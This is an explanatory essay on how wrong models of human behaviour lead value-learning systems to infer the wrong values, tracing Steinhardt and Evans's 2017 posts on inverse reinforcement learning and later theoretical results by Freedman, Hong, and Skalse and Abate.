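# Steinhardt and Evans on wrong human models in value learning

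## Why can a model predict well and still be wrong about what it cannot see?

Value learning means getting an AI system to infer what people want from evidence such as their behaviour, instead of specifying the goal by hand. Two blog posts from early 2017 describe how a system can predict a person's behaviour well and still get their values badly wrong because it makes wrong assumptions about how people act.

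Jacob Steinhardt wrote "Latent Variables and Model Mis-specification" (10 January 2017), and he and Owain Evans wrote the follow-up, "Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (7 February 2017). Steinhardt was then at Stanford University, where his work included defending machine-learning systems against tampered training data. Evans had already published on inferring the preferences of people who are ignorant or inconsistent. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, cite both posts at addresses on Steinhardt's WordPress blog, so neither first appeared on Bounded Regret, the newer blog that his forum posts link to from 2022 onwards. Rohin Shah, the lead author of that 2019 paper, republished both in late 2018 in a sequence on value learning at the AI Alignment Forum. The posts do not rank research problems,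 and they describe the method they criticise as promising. The claim that robustness to wrong models should be a research priority is an interpretation of them.

### Working backwards from actions

A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action, and researchers use it to represent what an agent wants. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward function from observed actions.

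Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give an everyday case. A supermarket stocks two packs of peanuts, an expensive one in flashy packaging and a cheaper one in dull packaging with more peanuts inside. A shopper buys the flashy pack while a robot watches and tries to work out what the shopper likes. In its Bayesian form the calculation is:

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) ∏ P(aᵢ | sᵢ, R)

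Here R is a candidate reward function, and P(R) is its plausibility before the robot has seen anything. Each factor P(aᵢ | sᵢ, R) is the probability that a person with reward function R would take action aᵢ in situation sᵢ. The robot has to get this probability from an assumption about how a person's reward function produces their actions, called the human model, because the data alone don't supply it. The usual choice is a Boltzmann-rational model, in which the person acts at random but better actions are exponentially more likely.

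An example with invented numbers shows how much this term can affect the robot's conclusion. Suppose the robot initially considers it equally likely that the shopper likes flashy packaging (flashy pack 1, dull pack 0) or likes a bargain (flashy pack 0, dull pack 1). A Boltzmann-rational shopper comparing both packs would choose the flashy one 73% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second. After five flashy purchases, the robot is 99.3% sure that the shopper likes flashy packaging. But the shopper never noticed the dull pack, which was cheaper. Someone who sees only one pack will buy it whatever their preferences, so under a correct human model the purchases are equally likely in both cases and the odds stay even. The arithmetic is valid under either model, and the robot's near certainty comes entirely from the false assumption that the shopper compared the packs.

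### When no setting of the model is right

Steinhardt makes this point more generally in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*. Machine learning is very good at predicting the kinds of signals it has observed, but people often care about something else. A scientist may care about the theory behind the measurements, an economist about the effects of a policy not yet enacted, and the builder of a self-driving car about the values that guide an expert driver. These are latent variables, quantities in a model that no one observes. People hope that a model that predicts the observed part well will also get the latent part right.

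Whether a model that predicts well is also right about what it cannot see depends on the model family. A regression model gives a probability distribution over an outcome y for each input x, determined by its parameters θ. Steinhardt calls the model well-specified if some setting of θ matches the true distribution, and mis-specified if none does. If the model is well-specified, then under some technical conditions the θ that predicts best approaches the true θ as data accumulate. A mis-specified model has no true θ to approach. Mis-specification is the normal case, and *Misspecification in Statistical Models* (2026), a page of working notes, says there are very few situations where we should think our models are well-specified. One reader of Steinhardt's post doubted that a model of a human being could be well-specified without modelling every neuron.

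The post illustrates the problem by fitting a straight line to part of a curve. With unlimited noiseless data from y = x², spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 1, the best-fitting line has slope 1 and intercept −1/6. It fits well by ordinary standards, accounting for about 94% of the variation in y and never missing by more than 0.17. For points between x = 2 and x = 3, the best line has slope 5 and intercept about −6.17, and it fits even better. The relationship has no single slope because it is not a line, yet either data set on its own would give a precise estimate of one. At x = 3, the line fitted to the lower range predicts 2.83, but the true value is 9.

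Overfitting is a different fault. It occurs when a model is too flexible for the amount of data, so noise drives the estimate. More data corrects it. Here, though, more points between 0 and 1 only make the estimated slope of 1 more certain, and the error at x = 3 stays at 6.17. Steinhardt blurs the contrast somewhat with another example, the correlation between margarine consumption and the divorce rate. As a reader objected, that correlation looks like coincidence, which would make it a case of overfitting.

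Another commenter argued that a capable AI system would not keep using a line. It would try other curves, find that a quadratic fits, and continue until it reached a model that seemed well-specified. That is right for this curve, because the line's errors follow a visible pattern, too low at both ends of the range and too high in the middle. But Steinhardt (2021) said in a Berkeley lecture, *Robustness and Model Mis-specification*, that simple models extrapolate with a bias, while complex ones fit the data but may vary widely outside it. He also reported the more hopeful finding that higher accuracy on familiar data often goes with higher accuracy on unfamiliar data. Both points concern quantities that someone can eventually measure, but with a latent variable there may be no pattern of errors to notice.

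### Calling a variable "utility"

The second half of the post covers models in which an unobserved variable z stands between x and y, which economists call structural equation models. In a model of consumer choice, x describes the customer, y is the product bought, and z is the customer's utility, meaning how much each product is worth to them. Unlike the slope of a line fitted to a curve, z can have a true value even when the model is wrong, since the customer presumably does like some things more than others. Steinhardt calls it "a notational sleight of hand" to fit the model to sales and treat the resulting z as the customer's actual utility. Labeling z "utility" does not make it so, and the customer's preferences may not even have the form of a utility function.

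His example is a drinks seller whose records leave out the weather. Suppose a customer choosing between cold lemonade and hot tea buys lemonade on 90% of warm days and 10% of cool ones (these figures are again invented). If half the days are warm, the records show lemonade half the time. A Boltzmann-rational model fitted to those records gives the two drinks equal utility. It predicts the share of lemonade in the records exactly, but it treats the customer as indifferent when the customer actually prefers lemonade on warm days and tea on cool ones. A seller who relies on this model in a heatwave will stock equal amounts of each drink and run out of lemonade.

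Steinhardt lists other ways the same omission can distort the result. If the records include something correlated with warm weather, such as sunscreen purchases, the model may treat it as a sign that the customer prefers cold drinks. Or the fitted model may assign more uncertainty to utility to account for variation it cannot explain. In practice, he expects a mixture of these effects, which would systematically bias conclusions about what customers want. Such errors matter more in timber auctions, where the designer needs the bidders' utility functions to predict how they would bid under untried rules.

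### Wrong answers and missing answers

Non-identifiability is a separate problem, in which several reward functions fit the data equally well even though the human model is correct. Suppose a customer is Boltzmann-rational and values lemonade at 2 and tea at 0. That customer picks lemonade 88% of the time. A customer who values them at 12 and 10 does the same, because adding the same amount to every option's value doesn't change the choice probabilities. This ambiguity is harmless here because both customers rank the drinks the same way. The ambiguity is worse if the shop has never sold coffee, because the sales records then fit any value for coffee.

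In these cases, the truth is still among the candidates, the probability stays spread over all of them, and the right new evidence (a week of coffee on the menu) would narrow them down. Under mis-specification, the probability concentrates on a wrong answer, and more evidence of the same kind makes the robot more confident in it. Ten flashy packs of peanuts would raise its confidence from 99.3% to 99.995%.

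Fixing one of the two problems can cause the other. A designer who distrusts every fixed human model might let the system learn the human model along with the reward function. But Shah and colleagues point out that a person who perfectly maximises a reward function behaves exactly like one who perfectly minimises its negative. So although a family of models broad enough to include both contains the true one, behaviour alone cannot identify it.

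### Judging a model by situations that did not happen

Steinhardt suggested a stricter standard, under which a model should predict well in a wide range of situations that could have arisen, not only in the kind that supplied its data. He called this counterfactual reasoning. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) gives the term the narrower meaning usual in work on causation, which is asking what would have followed in an episode that actually occurred if one decision had been different and the background circumstances had stayed the same. Steinhardt's broader sense includes fitting a line between 0 and 1 and testing it between 2 and 3, or testing the drinks model in a heatwave.

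The standard gives some meaning back to the parameters of a wrong model. Even if there is no true θ, one value can still be good in that it works almost everywhere. Newtonian physics is strictly false, but it is useful to know that gravity at the Earth's surface is 9.8 metres per second squared. The requirement is stricter for latent variables. If a feature of a person's utility function would change their action in some counterfactual situation, the model has to get that feature right or it will fail there. The model should also predict the effects of a new policy correctly, as long as the policy leads to one of the situations considered.

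Steinhardt admitted a large gap in the proposal. He did not know how anyone would train a model to meet this standard, because the situations it covers mostly never happen and so leave no data to learn from. He claimed that the proposal offered an end goal with good properties. He also called for benchmarks to test this ability and said he would be happy to provide money for them.

A reader from Johns Hopkins University objected, "I don't know how counterfactuals get you around model misspecification." On this view, a counterfactual is another quantity to estimate, and a wrong model will spoil that estimate like any other. Later work supports this. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes counterfactual reasoning as highly model-dependent and lists mis-specification among its persistent obstacles. *Probabilistic Modelling is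 Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) shows that even a perfect fit is not enough. Its example is a model of how aspirin shortens headaches, with a hidden term for whatever is particular to the patient. That term follows a bell curve centred on zero, so reversing its sign for some doses leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. But the two versions give different answers for how long a given patient's headache would have lasted on another dose. By contrast, *Causality in the human niche* (2025) calls counterfactual thinking an adaptive strategy people use to cope with mis-specified models, though it too computes each counterfactual from a causal model that someone has to supply.

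The objection is correct about counterfactuals that come from the model itself. The line fitted between 0 and 1 gives 2.83 at x = 3, whatever we call that prediction. The objection has less force against Steinhardt's proposal as he framed it, which was a standard for judging models. One real measurement at x = 3 shows that the line is wrong there, but it does not supply a better one. The best line over the whole range from 0 to 3 is y = 3x − 1.5, which misses by 1.5 at both ends and is far worse at zero than the line it replaces. Someone still has to take the measurement and think of adding a square term.

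The same reader recommended "multiply robust" methods, which combine several component models and stay accurate even if only some of them are correct. A doubly robust estimate, for example, needs only one of its two models to be correct. These methods do protect against model errors in the problems the reader had in mind, such as missing data. It is harder to see how they would apply to IRL, where a single human model links actions to values and there is no obvious second way to infer values from actions.

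Even a model that passes such tests may have the values wrong. Shah and colleagues ran simulated agents through small grid mazes and had a neural network learn each agent's way of planning and its reward function together, from scratch. They then moved the walls, a modest counterfactual test. For an agent that planned perfectly, the network predicted 72% of moves in the new mazes, the best score of any method they compared, but acting on the reward function it had learned earned only 2.6% of the available reward. A method that assumed near-perfect planning predicted only 26% of moves, partly because several moves are often equally good, yet its reward function earned 98%. The network's mistakes about planning and about reward could offset each other in its predictions, even after the walls moved. In their February post, Steinhardt and Evans gave a human example, a smoker who would keep smoking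 in almost any situation one could test but may still not value it.

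## How does a wrong model of a person lead to wrong values?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had proposed IRL as a way for AI systems to learn human values. Steinhardt and Evans wrote their joint post with that use in mind, and were thinking of systems far more powerful than any person. They describe three things a designer can get wrong about someone: which actions the person can take, what the person knows, and what the person is planning.

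### Actions and information

A system that overestimates what people can do will misinterpret why they don't do certain things. It may infer that a commuter who drives to work every day dislikes trains, when perhaps no train runs early enough.

IRL also needs a record of actions. When an expert parks a car, a computer can log every turn of the wheel. A video of two co-pilots is much harder to use, because the frames jump forward in time and an action may be as slight as a nod or a nudge of the controls. It may also be unclear what counts as a choice. If somebody attacks one of the pilots and he hits back by reflex, the blow may reveal nothing about what he values. Software that labels actions in video will classify the blow as a choice or not before any inference about values begins. Steinhardt and Evans point out that IRL cannot learn the right classification from the data, because the data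 don't include the mental processes that connect values to movements.

Logs of clicks and scrolling avoid the labelling problem, but they leave out people who rarely use computers and most preferences about physical activities. Training a system to copy what people do, instead of learning their values, does not help much either, because the system would still have to recognise the actions and could not perform most of them. Even for the same task, a 1930s driver's habits would be hard to adapt to a self-driving car.

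People's beliefs are as hidden as their values. Suppose someone walks to a cafe, finds it closed, and walks home. A system that assumes people know every relevant fact cannot explain the trip as an attempt to get a drink, so it concludes that the person wanted a walk. If someone else keeps forgetting a laptop password and resetting it, the system may conclude that resetting passwords is the goal. The cafe error is easier to fix, because a designer can allow for people not knowing the opening hours. Standard models of limited information describe a person who has not yet learned something, so they fit poorly with someone who learned a password and forgot it while remembering other strings of characters.

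Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, had already built a human model that allows for false beliefs. In one example, a person in a small grid town takes the long way round, passes a noodle shop that has closed, and eats at a vegetarian cafe. The person may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed, or may have wanted the vegetarian cafe all along and taken the long route to avoid a tempting doughnut shop. Their model allows both explanations, as did the people they asked to explain the same walk. Allowing for false beliefs avoids a confident error about what the person likes, but it also means that a single walk is not enough to infer their preferences.

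### Alice and the deadline

Steinhardt and Evans's most detailed example is procrastination, which they illustrate with a small simulation. Alice has 9 days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, for a reward of −1, or relaxes, for a reward of 0. If she works, she later receives a reward R, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. The system tries to infer R, which represents how much she cares about finishing, from her choices. If R is below 1, the task is not worth the work.

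A fully rational person would do this task on day 1 or never, because waiting gains nothing. Alice relaxes for eight days and works on the ninth. One common explanation is hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. Suppose k = 1, the effort of the work counts as −1, a reward of 2.5 arrives the day after the work, and the penalty for lateness is small enough to ignore (these numbers are invented). On any day before the last, working now is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to Alice, and working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 ≈ 0.33. She therefore plans to work tomorrow, but the next day she makes the same comparison and puts it off again. On the last day she can't postpone it, and she works because 0.25 is better than nothing. She cared about the task throughout, since the reward was worth two and a half times the effort.

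The simulation compares two human models. The "Optimal" model assumes that Alice is Boltzmann-rational, with an unknown amount of randomness. The "Possibly Discounting" model allows for this randomness and for hyperbolic discounting of unknown strength. After six days of relaxing, the Optimal model assigns a very high probability to R being below 1, meaning that Alice does not care about the task. The Possibly Discounting model never assigns this a high probability. When Alice finishes on day 9, the Optimal model's average estimate of R jumps back to only slightly above its starting value.

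The final estimate reflects almost nothing that Alice did, although the jump looks like a recovery. A rational person with little randomness in her choices would never relax for eight days and then work, so under the Optimal model the only remaining explanation is that Alice acts more or less at random. Someone who tossed a coin each morning would make the same nine choices with probability 1/512, whether R were 0 or 10. As with the shopper who saw only one pack of peanuts, such data cannot change the starting assumption, so the estimate returns to it. By then, an assistant relying on the day-6 estimate might already have removed the paper from her calendar. A longer deadline would widen the gap between the two models.

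Steinhardt and Evans chose Alice's nine actions themselves, and the model that does better contains the explanation they had in mind. Evans and colleagues had earlier compared the same approach with human judgement by showing 50 people the choices of someone who went to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian cafe once. Their model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe, and 54% of the participants thought the same. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. The agreement is weak evidence because the 54% had a margin of error of 7 points, and because participants' guesses are a poor substitute for knowing what a real person wants.

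The simulation also fixes the cost of work at 1 every day. If the cost varies and only the person sees it, even a patient person has a reason to wait, because tomorrow may be easier. *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) shows how much depends on such assumptions. It uses a simpler form of discounting in which β multiplies the value of everything after today, so β = 1 means no bias towards the present. Suppose an observer sees only when people finish, and those who have not yet finished become steadily more likely to do so as the deadline approaches. Heidhues and Strack prove that for every value of β, some distribution of costs and benefits fits these data, at least if people foresee their own impatience either perfectly or not at all.

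In one of Heidhues and Strack's examples, the true β is 1 and an analyst has unlimited data on a task with five periods. The analyst knows the mean and spread of the payoffs but assumes the wrong shape for their distribution. The resulting estimates of β range from 0.56 to 0.82, depending on the shape assumed. A bell curve gives about 0.82, yet the average log-probability of the data is −1.59187, compared with −1.59186 under the true distribution. With a difference that small, the analyst would need completion times from at least tens of thousands of people before the data favoured the truth by three to one. So a designer who adds discounting to the human model, as in Alice's case, may find a bias that the person does not have. Heidhues and Strack show that different data can help. If the analyst knew the long-run discount rate, and also what people would pay each day for someone else to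 finish the task at once, 20 periods could be enough to identify β in this example, but five would not.

### Ninety-nine dull days

Plans that last for months are harder still to infer. Online services mostly hold short records of many people, which reveal little about any one person's plan. If polls of different voters show a candidate's support rising by two points, perhaps 2% of voters switched to her, or perhaps 6% switched to her and 4% switched away. In the same way, two people doing different things today may have different plans or be at different stages of the same one. Longer records have gaps. A web company may have a record of a student reading course notes most days, but not of the exam or the internship that follows. Shah, in his note on Steinhardt and Evans's post, observed that this is a practical problem that would disappear if one had a person's entire policy.

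The problem remains even with complete records. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A system that models the person as enjoying boring tasks will predict their behavior correctly 99% of the time. A system that accounts for the goal could be right every time, but a small error elsewhere in its human model could bring its accuracy below 99%.

Researchers usually score predictions by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. Steinhardt and Evans do not work this out for their example, but the sum is short. A model that gives "does boring work" a probability of 0.99 every day scores

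99 ln 0.99 + ln 0.01 ≈ −5.60

and 4.61 of that loss comes from the last day. A model that understands the goal beats it only if the probabilities it gives to the observed actions have a geometric mean above about 0.946. If it gives 0.99 to the right action every day, including day 100, it wins by 99 to 1. But suppose it is slightly wrong about how steadily people work, expects a day off once in every fifteen, and so gives each observed action a probability of 0.933. The data then favour the theory that the person enjoys boring tasks by nearly four to one. Longer plans leave less room for error. For a goal on day 1,000, against a rival that gives boring work a probability of 0.999, the threshold rises to about 0.992.

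Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on the "important" predictions, those closely tied to the reward function. Day 100 alone would easily separate the two theories. But someone has to pick out day 100, which already requires some idea of the goal.

Steinhardt and Evans also consider the objection that real behaviour is much richer than a daily choice between boring work and something else. A model that understood a student's goal could therefore make better predictions every day, not just at the end. For example, a student who read dull material for pleasure would have no reason to follow the syllabus or practise on old exam papers. They call this objection reasonable, but reply that similar reasoning failed in language modelling. Linguists hold that sentences have a nested, tree-like structure. In "the keys to the old cabinet are missing", the verb agrees with "keys" and not with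 the nearer noun. Yet the models that best predicted the next word treated language as a simple sequence. An n-gram model, for example, looks only at the previous few words. Models with trees built in did worse, or at least few people adopted them. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that this is probably because trees help only in uncommon sentences, and that understanding people's plans might improve predictions just as rarely.

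Language models have changed a great deal since 2017, and n-grams were nearing their limits even before then. *Scaling Recurrent Neural Network Language Models* (2015) estimated that no amount of text would bring a five-word model much below a perplexity of 73 on its test set. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean probability that a model gives to the actual next word, so lower is better. *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015), a set of lecture notes, reports that recurrent networks, which carry information forward from word to word, generally did better than neural networks restricted to a short window. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an n-gram model with no limit on n, built from 5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It predicts the next token correctly 47% of the time, and combining it with large neural models greatly reduces their perplexity.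 Counting word sequences can still improve predictions, but the large neural models that now dominate the field use far more context than a few words. With enough data and a flexible enough model, capturing long-range structure improves prediction, which favours the objection.

The reply is still partly right. The successful networks learn a good deal of grammar without having the linguists' trees built in, and none of their parts is labelled as a syntax tree. Likewise, a large network that predicted people's behaviour very well might have learned their goals without containing anything a designer could simply read off as their values. A model with a better average score can also make worse predictions in some cases. In *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models, had an average perplexity (lower is better) of 47.13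 on ordinary test text, against 53.56 for an older recurrent design, but the older design had the lower perplexity on sentences from a grammar benchmark.

### Bob the smoker

The theory that someone enjoys boring tasks wrongly predicts that they would turn down a short cut to the goal. Steinhardt's counterfactual standard would detect that mistake, but not the one in the joint post's last example.

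In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, Bob has smoked for years and would continue even if a universally effective treatment existed. He may be in denial about the health effects, or he may think he would relapse anyway. They argue that his behavior doesn't prove he values smoking, and that an AI assistant should not offer him cigarettes at random moments. They say that not offering them wouldn't be paternalism, because the assistant would be serving Bob's values rather than someone else's. Evans and colleagues had used a similar case in 2015, of a daily smoker who wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette.

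The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour across a wide range of situations, including many that have not happened. People reject it because they know something about addiction, but that knowledge is hard to formalise. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard IRL would not infer a person's true values even with unlimited data from random counterfactual situations. They call this a more profound kind of mis-specification. Standard IRL is mis-specified because its human model cannot represent an addiction that drives behaviour against a person's values. If a designer added addiction to the model, it could explain everything Bob does either by addiction or by his valuing smoking, so his values would be non-identifiable.

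One commenter thought the example was confused. On this view, Bob does prefer to smoke and only believes that he prefers not to. The impression that his "true" self wants something else comes from his dislike of what he sees in himself, and it causes trouble only for a model that assumes people's preferences match their beliefs about them. This objection weakens the claim that Bob has true values which IRL gets wrong, but it leaves open what the assistant should do. Bob's behaviour still conflicts with his view of himself, and a system that learns only from behaviour will follow the behaviour without anyone having decided that it should.

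Steinhardt and Evans suggest a partial solution. People's decisions tend to be closer to their values when they put more effort into them, by thinking for longer, consulting experts or trying out the options first. If so, it would be enough to predict what people would choose after sufficient reflection. They mention proposals of this kind by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, but say they remain difficult to turn into safe and practical algorithms. The suggestion also qualifies what they say about Bob, because a choice made on reflection is itself behaviour in a counterfactual situation. If Bob would give up smoking after careful thought, the theory that he values smoking makes a wrong prediction there. Standard IRL would count that choice as one observation among many thousands. Giving it more weight requires a judgement, not supplied by the data, about which choices reveal values.

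### What the posts ask of researchers

Steinhardt described inferring latent variables as "a potentially important sub-problem" in building safe AI. He expected counterfactual reasoning to be an important challenge, especially where reliability matters, and thought it would require researchers to change how they evaluate their models. Steinhardt and Evans recommend less in their joint post. They hope that people working on IRL will anticipate and address these failures, and they say that more careful ways of constructing human models might be necessary.

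This is advice to people who have already chosen to work on value learning. One could use the posts to argue that the problem should be a priority, because good predictions can hide the error, more data of the same kind may not correct it, and it does more harm as the system becomes more powerful. But Steinhardt and Evans do not make that argument, and Bob's example suggests that some inferred values would still be wrong even if the counterfactual reasoning Steinhardt recommended succeeded. Steinhardt and Evans also do not say how far the inferred values will be from the true ones when the human model is only slightly wrong.

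## How much harm does a slightly wrong human model do?

Later researchers tried to measure the damage, and they disagree about whether a small error in the human model does only a little harm.

### Being wrong about someone's options

Freedman and colleagues, who cite the joint post, studied the mistake in the peanut example, where the robot is wrong about which options the person had. They built four 20-by-20 grids containing lava and a goal worth 2. A simulated person had a set of possible routes and demonstrated the best one. The robot assumed a different set and tried to infer how much the person minded lava and each extra step. They then let the robot act on its conclusions and measured its regret, which is how much less true reward it earned than a robot given the right set. They left out cases where the person took a route outside the robot's assumed set, because the robot would then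 detect that its model was wrong and could fall back on something safe.

They ran 24 trials for each kind of error:

| Could the person take the best route? | Routes the robot assumed | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too few | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too many | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| No | Too many | 0.228 |
| No | Some missing, some extra | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the wrong set often made no difference. When the person could take the best route, the errors also roughly cancelled on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that this cancellation is expected for sets that are too small or too large. Swapping the person's set with the robot's turns one error into the other and reverses the sign of the regret, so the regret averages zero over an even mixture of the two.

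The serious harm came when the person could not take the best route and the robot's set of possible routes both included some the person couldn't take and left out some they could. Regret in the worst trial was 24.7, about twelve times the value of the goal. This can happen when all of the person's routes are bad and the least bad of them is the worst in the robot's set. The robot then infers that the person likes lava and long walks, when in fact they dislike both.

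Freedman and colleagues suggest having the robot assume the person had a generous set of options, since extra options did less harm than missing ones. But the robot in the peanut example assumed an extra option and still misjudged the shopper, who had noticed only one pack. A larger set is guaranteed to include something worse than the person's choice only if the person had at least two options of different value.

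The sets in these trials were random. In a fifth grid, Freedman and colleagues had the person consider only routes that ended at the goal, which is a more natural limitation. The robot also considered one route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, and that extra route produced a regret of 0.666.

### A pessimistic theorem and a hopeful one

A human model can also be wrong by giving every action slightly the wrong probability. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether the inferred reward function is then only slightly wrong. They describe a reward function by its parameters θ and measure its error as the squared distance between the inferred and true θ. They measure the human model's error as its KL divergence from the person's behaviour, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of an action's true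 probability to the probability the model gives it. The divergence is zero for a perfect model.

Their first theorem shows that a slightly wrong human model can lead to a badly wrong reward function when actions are continuous, like pressure on a pedal. For any human model, data set and tolerance, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that tolerance of the model's predictions in every situation, but whose inferred reward function is wrong by more than half the largest possible squared error.

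In Steinhardt and Evans's illustration, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. θ is near 0 if they prefer low numbers and near 1 if they prefer high ones. The person is Boltzmann-rational, except that if θ is below 0.001, they are a billion times more drawn to a tiny region around the number 1. Suppose this region is a trillionth wide (a width I chose arbitrarily). The person lands in it about 0.06% of the time, and the divergence is only about 0.01. But a robot that sees one pick from that region infers that θ is near 1 when it is actually near 0.

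Hong and colleagues point out that a person is unlikely to behave this way, because the quirk affects exactly the action that appears in the data. The data set is also unusual, since this person would make such a choice only about once in 1,700 tries.

Their second theorem gives the hopeful answer:

expected reward error ≤ (2/c) × model error

The expectation is over the data sets the person might produce, and the model error is the divergence averaged over the situations the person actually meets. Halving the model error therefore halves the limit on the reward error. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which requires the log-probability of every action to curve downwards by at least c as θ changes. Roughly, once an action starts to become less likely as θ rises, it cannot become more likely again. Sensible behaviour can break this condition. Hong and colleagues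 describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

Even where the condition holds, c may be very small. For a Boltzmann-rational customer choosing between lemonade and tea, let θ be the difference in value and p the probability of choosing lemonade. The curvature is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an indifferent customer but 0.0099 for one who picks lemonade 99% of the time. If the robot has to allow for customers with preferences this strong, 2/c is about 200.

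Hong and colleagues also work out how large the model error can be for particular biases. One is a wrong discount factor, the number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. If the person's discount factor is γ* and the robot assumes γ, the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (maximum reward) × |γ − γ*| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ*))

With 4 actions, a maximum reward of 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95, the formula gives an upper limit on the divergence of 8 × 0.04 / (0.01 × 0.05) = 640. A model that used no information about the person and gave each action a probability of a quarter would have a divergence of at most 1.39. The formula guarantees a divergence that low only if the two discount factors differ by no more than about 0.00002. The real divergence may be far smaller than 640.

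The experiments are more encouraging, because the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the error in the human model. In three small gridworlds, the robot had to infer the value of a distant goal from simulated people who could settle for a nearer reward. Moves went astray 30% of the time, and some of these people underestimated this risk, while others discounted the future too heavily. Hong and colleagues found the same relationship between the two errors in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, where the robot inferred the landing pad's position from simulated pilots who misjudged their engines or were still learning to fly.

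Hong and colleagues then recruited 10 people to play a version of the game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers pooled the flights, trained one policy to imitate them, and treated it as the true human policy. They gave the robot a series of human models that mixed this policy with near-perfect piloting. The more of the human policy a model contained, the smaller the reward error.

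This is weak evidence about real attempts to improve a human model. The mixtures moved straight towards the right answer, whereas a researcher might remove one bias and leave another that the first had been offsetting. Pooling the flights also hid differences between the players, and the robot had to infer only one number.

### Which mistakes are safe

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked which errors in the human model do no harm. Suppose a system assumes one human model while people follow another. The assumed model is robust to this error if, given unlimited data, the system infers a reward function equivalent to the true one, whatever the person wants. The looser of their two standards of equivalence requires the two reward functions to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same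 order.

A system that assumes people act optimally tolerates no error under either standard. A system that assumes they are Boltzmann-rational tolerates some. It recovers the correct optimal policies exactly when the person's best action in every situation is also their most likely one, provided they take every action at least occasionally. Someone who does the best thing 60% of the time and otherwise picks at random is not Boltzmann-rational, but this system will still learn what is best for them. A procrastinator doesn't meet the condition, because working today is their best action but relaxing is their most likely one.

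Under the stricter standard, the Boltzmann-rational model can be wrong only about how randomly people choose. A customer who picks lemonade 88% of the time may value it 2 points more than tea, or 1 point more if they choose less randomly than the system assumes, but the system correctly ranks lemonade above tea in both cases.

A wrong discount factor violates even the looser standard for nearly any human model. Suppose a reward function includes a kind of loan that pays 1,000 now and costs 1,053 at the next step. To someone with a discount factor of 0.95, the repayment is worth 1,000 today, so the loan is worth nothing and has no effect on behaviour. A system that assumes 0.95 therefore cannot tell from behaviour whether the person's reward function includes the loan, and it may learn one that does. But if the discount factor is really 0.99, the same repayment costs 1,042 in today's terms.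 A system that plans with the true discount factor will then change its plans to avoid a loss of 42 that the person does not face.

Wrong beliefs about how the environment works cause similar trouble. A bet that wins 99 with a probability of 1%, and otherwise loses 1, is worth nothing on average. If the chance of winning is really 2%, the bet is worth 1 on average, and this gap grows without limit as the stakes rise.

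A nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward function. Skalse and Abate, who had presumed in 2023 that it would give one, show this in their next paper.

### Another way to measure the error

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate reject the squared distance that Hong and colleagues used. Of the two customers described earlier, one values lemonade at 2 and tea at 0, and the other values them at 12 and 10. They make the same choices, yet the squared distance between their values is 200. It is only 0.02 between a customer who values lemonade at 0.1 and tea at 0 and one who values them at 0 and 0.1, even though these two have opposite preferences.

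They use the STARC distance instead. It first removes whatever cannot affect the ranking of policies, such as a constant added to every reward or a loan that is worth nothing at the chosen discount factor. It then rescales each reward function to length 1 and takes half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. The distance is 0 for the first pair of customers and 1 for the second.

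By this measure, a tiny change in behaviour can do the greatest possible harm. Skalse and Abate prove that a human model is safe against small changes only if very different reward functions always lead to clearly different behaviour. No continuous human model, including the Boltzmann-rational model, has this property. The second pair of customers, who choose lemonade 52.5% and 47.5% of the time, shows why. If they valued their favourite drink at only 0.001, the gap would shrink to 0.05 percentage points, but the STARC distance would still be 1. A model wrong by that much could reverse the inferred preference.

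Skalse and Abate also prove that if the assumed discount factor is wrong at all, a system cannot guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the rescaled reward functions. In the loan example, a small error is no safer because nothing in the person's behaviour limits the size of the loan. If the system assumes 0.99 and the true value is 0.9901, a loan of 1,000 creates a discrepancy of 0.1, but a loan of a million creates one of about 100. The same result holds for errors about how the environment works, while a wrong estimate of people's randomness remains harmless.

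### Why the two groups disagree

These theorems are compatible because each group measures something different and makes different assumptions. The STARC distance doesn't depend on how much a person cares, so reversing a preference worth 0.001 counts as the worst possible error, even though the customer would hardly notice the wrong drink. That mistake is trivial under the squared distance, which seems closer to what matters in this case.

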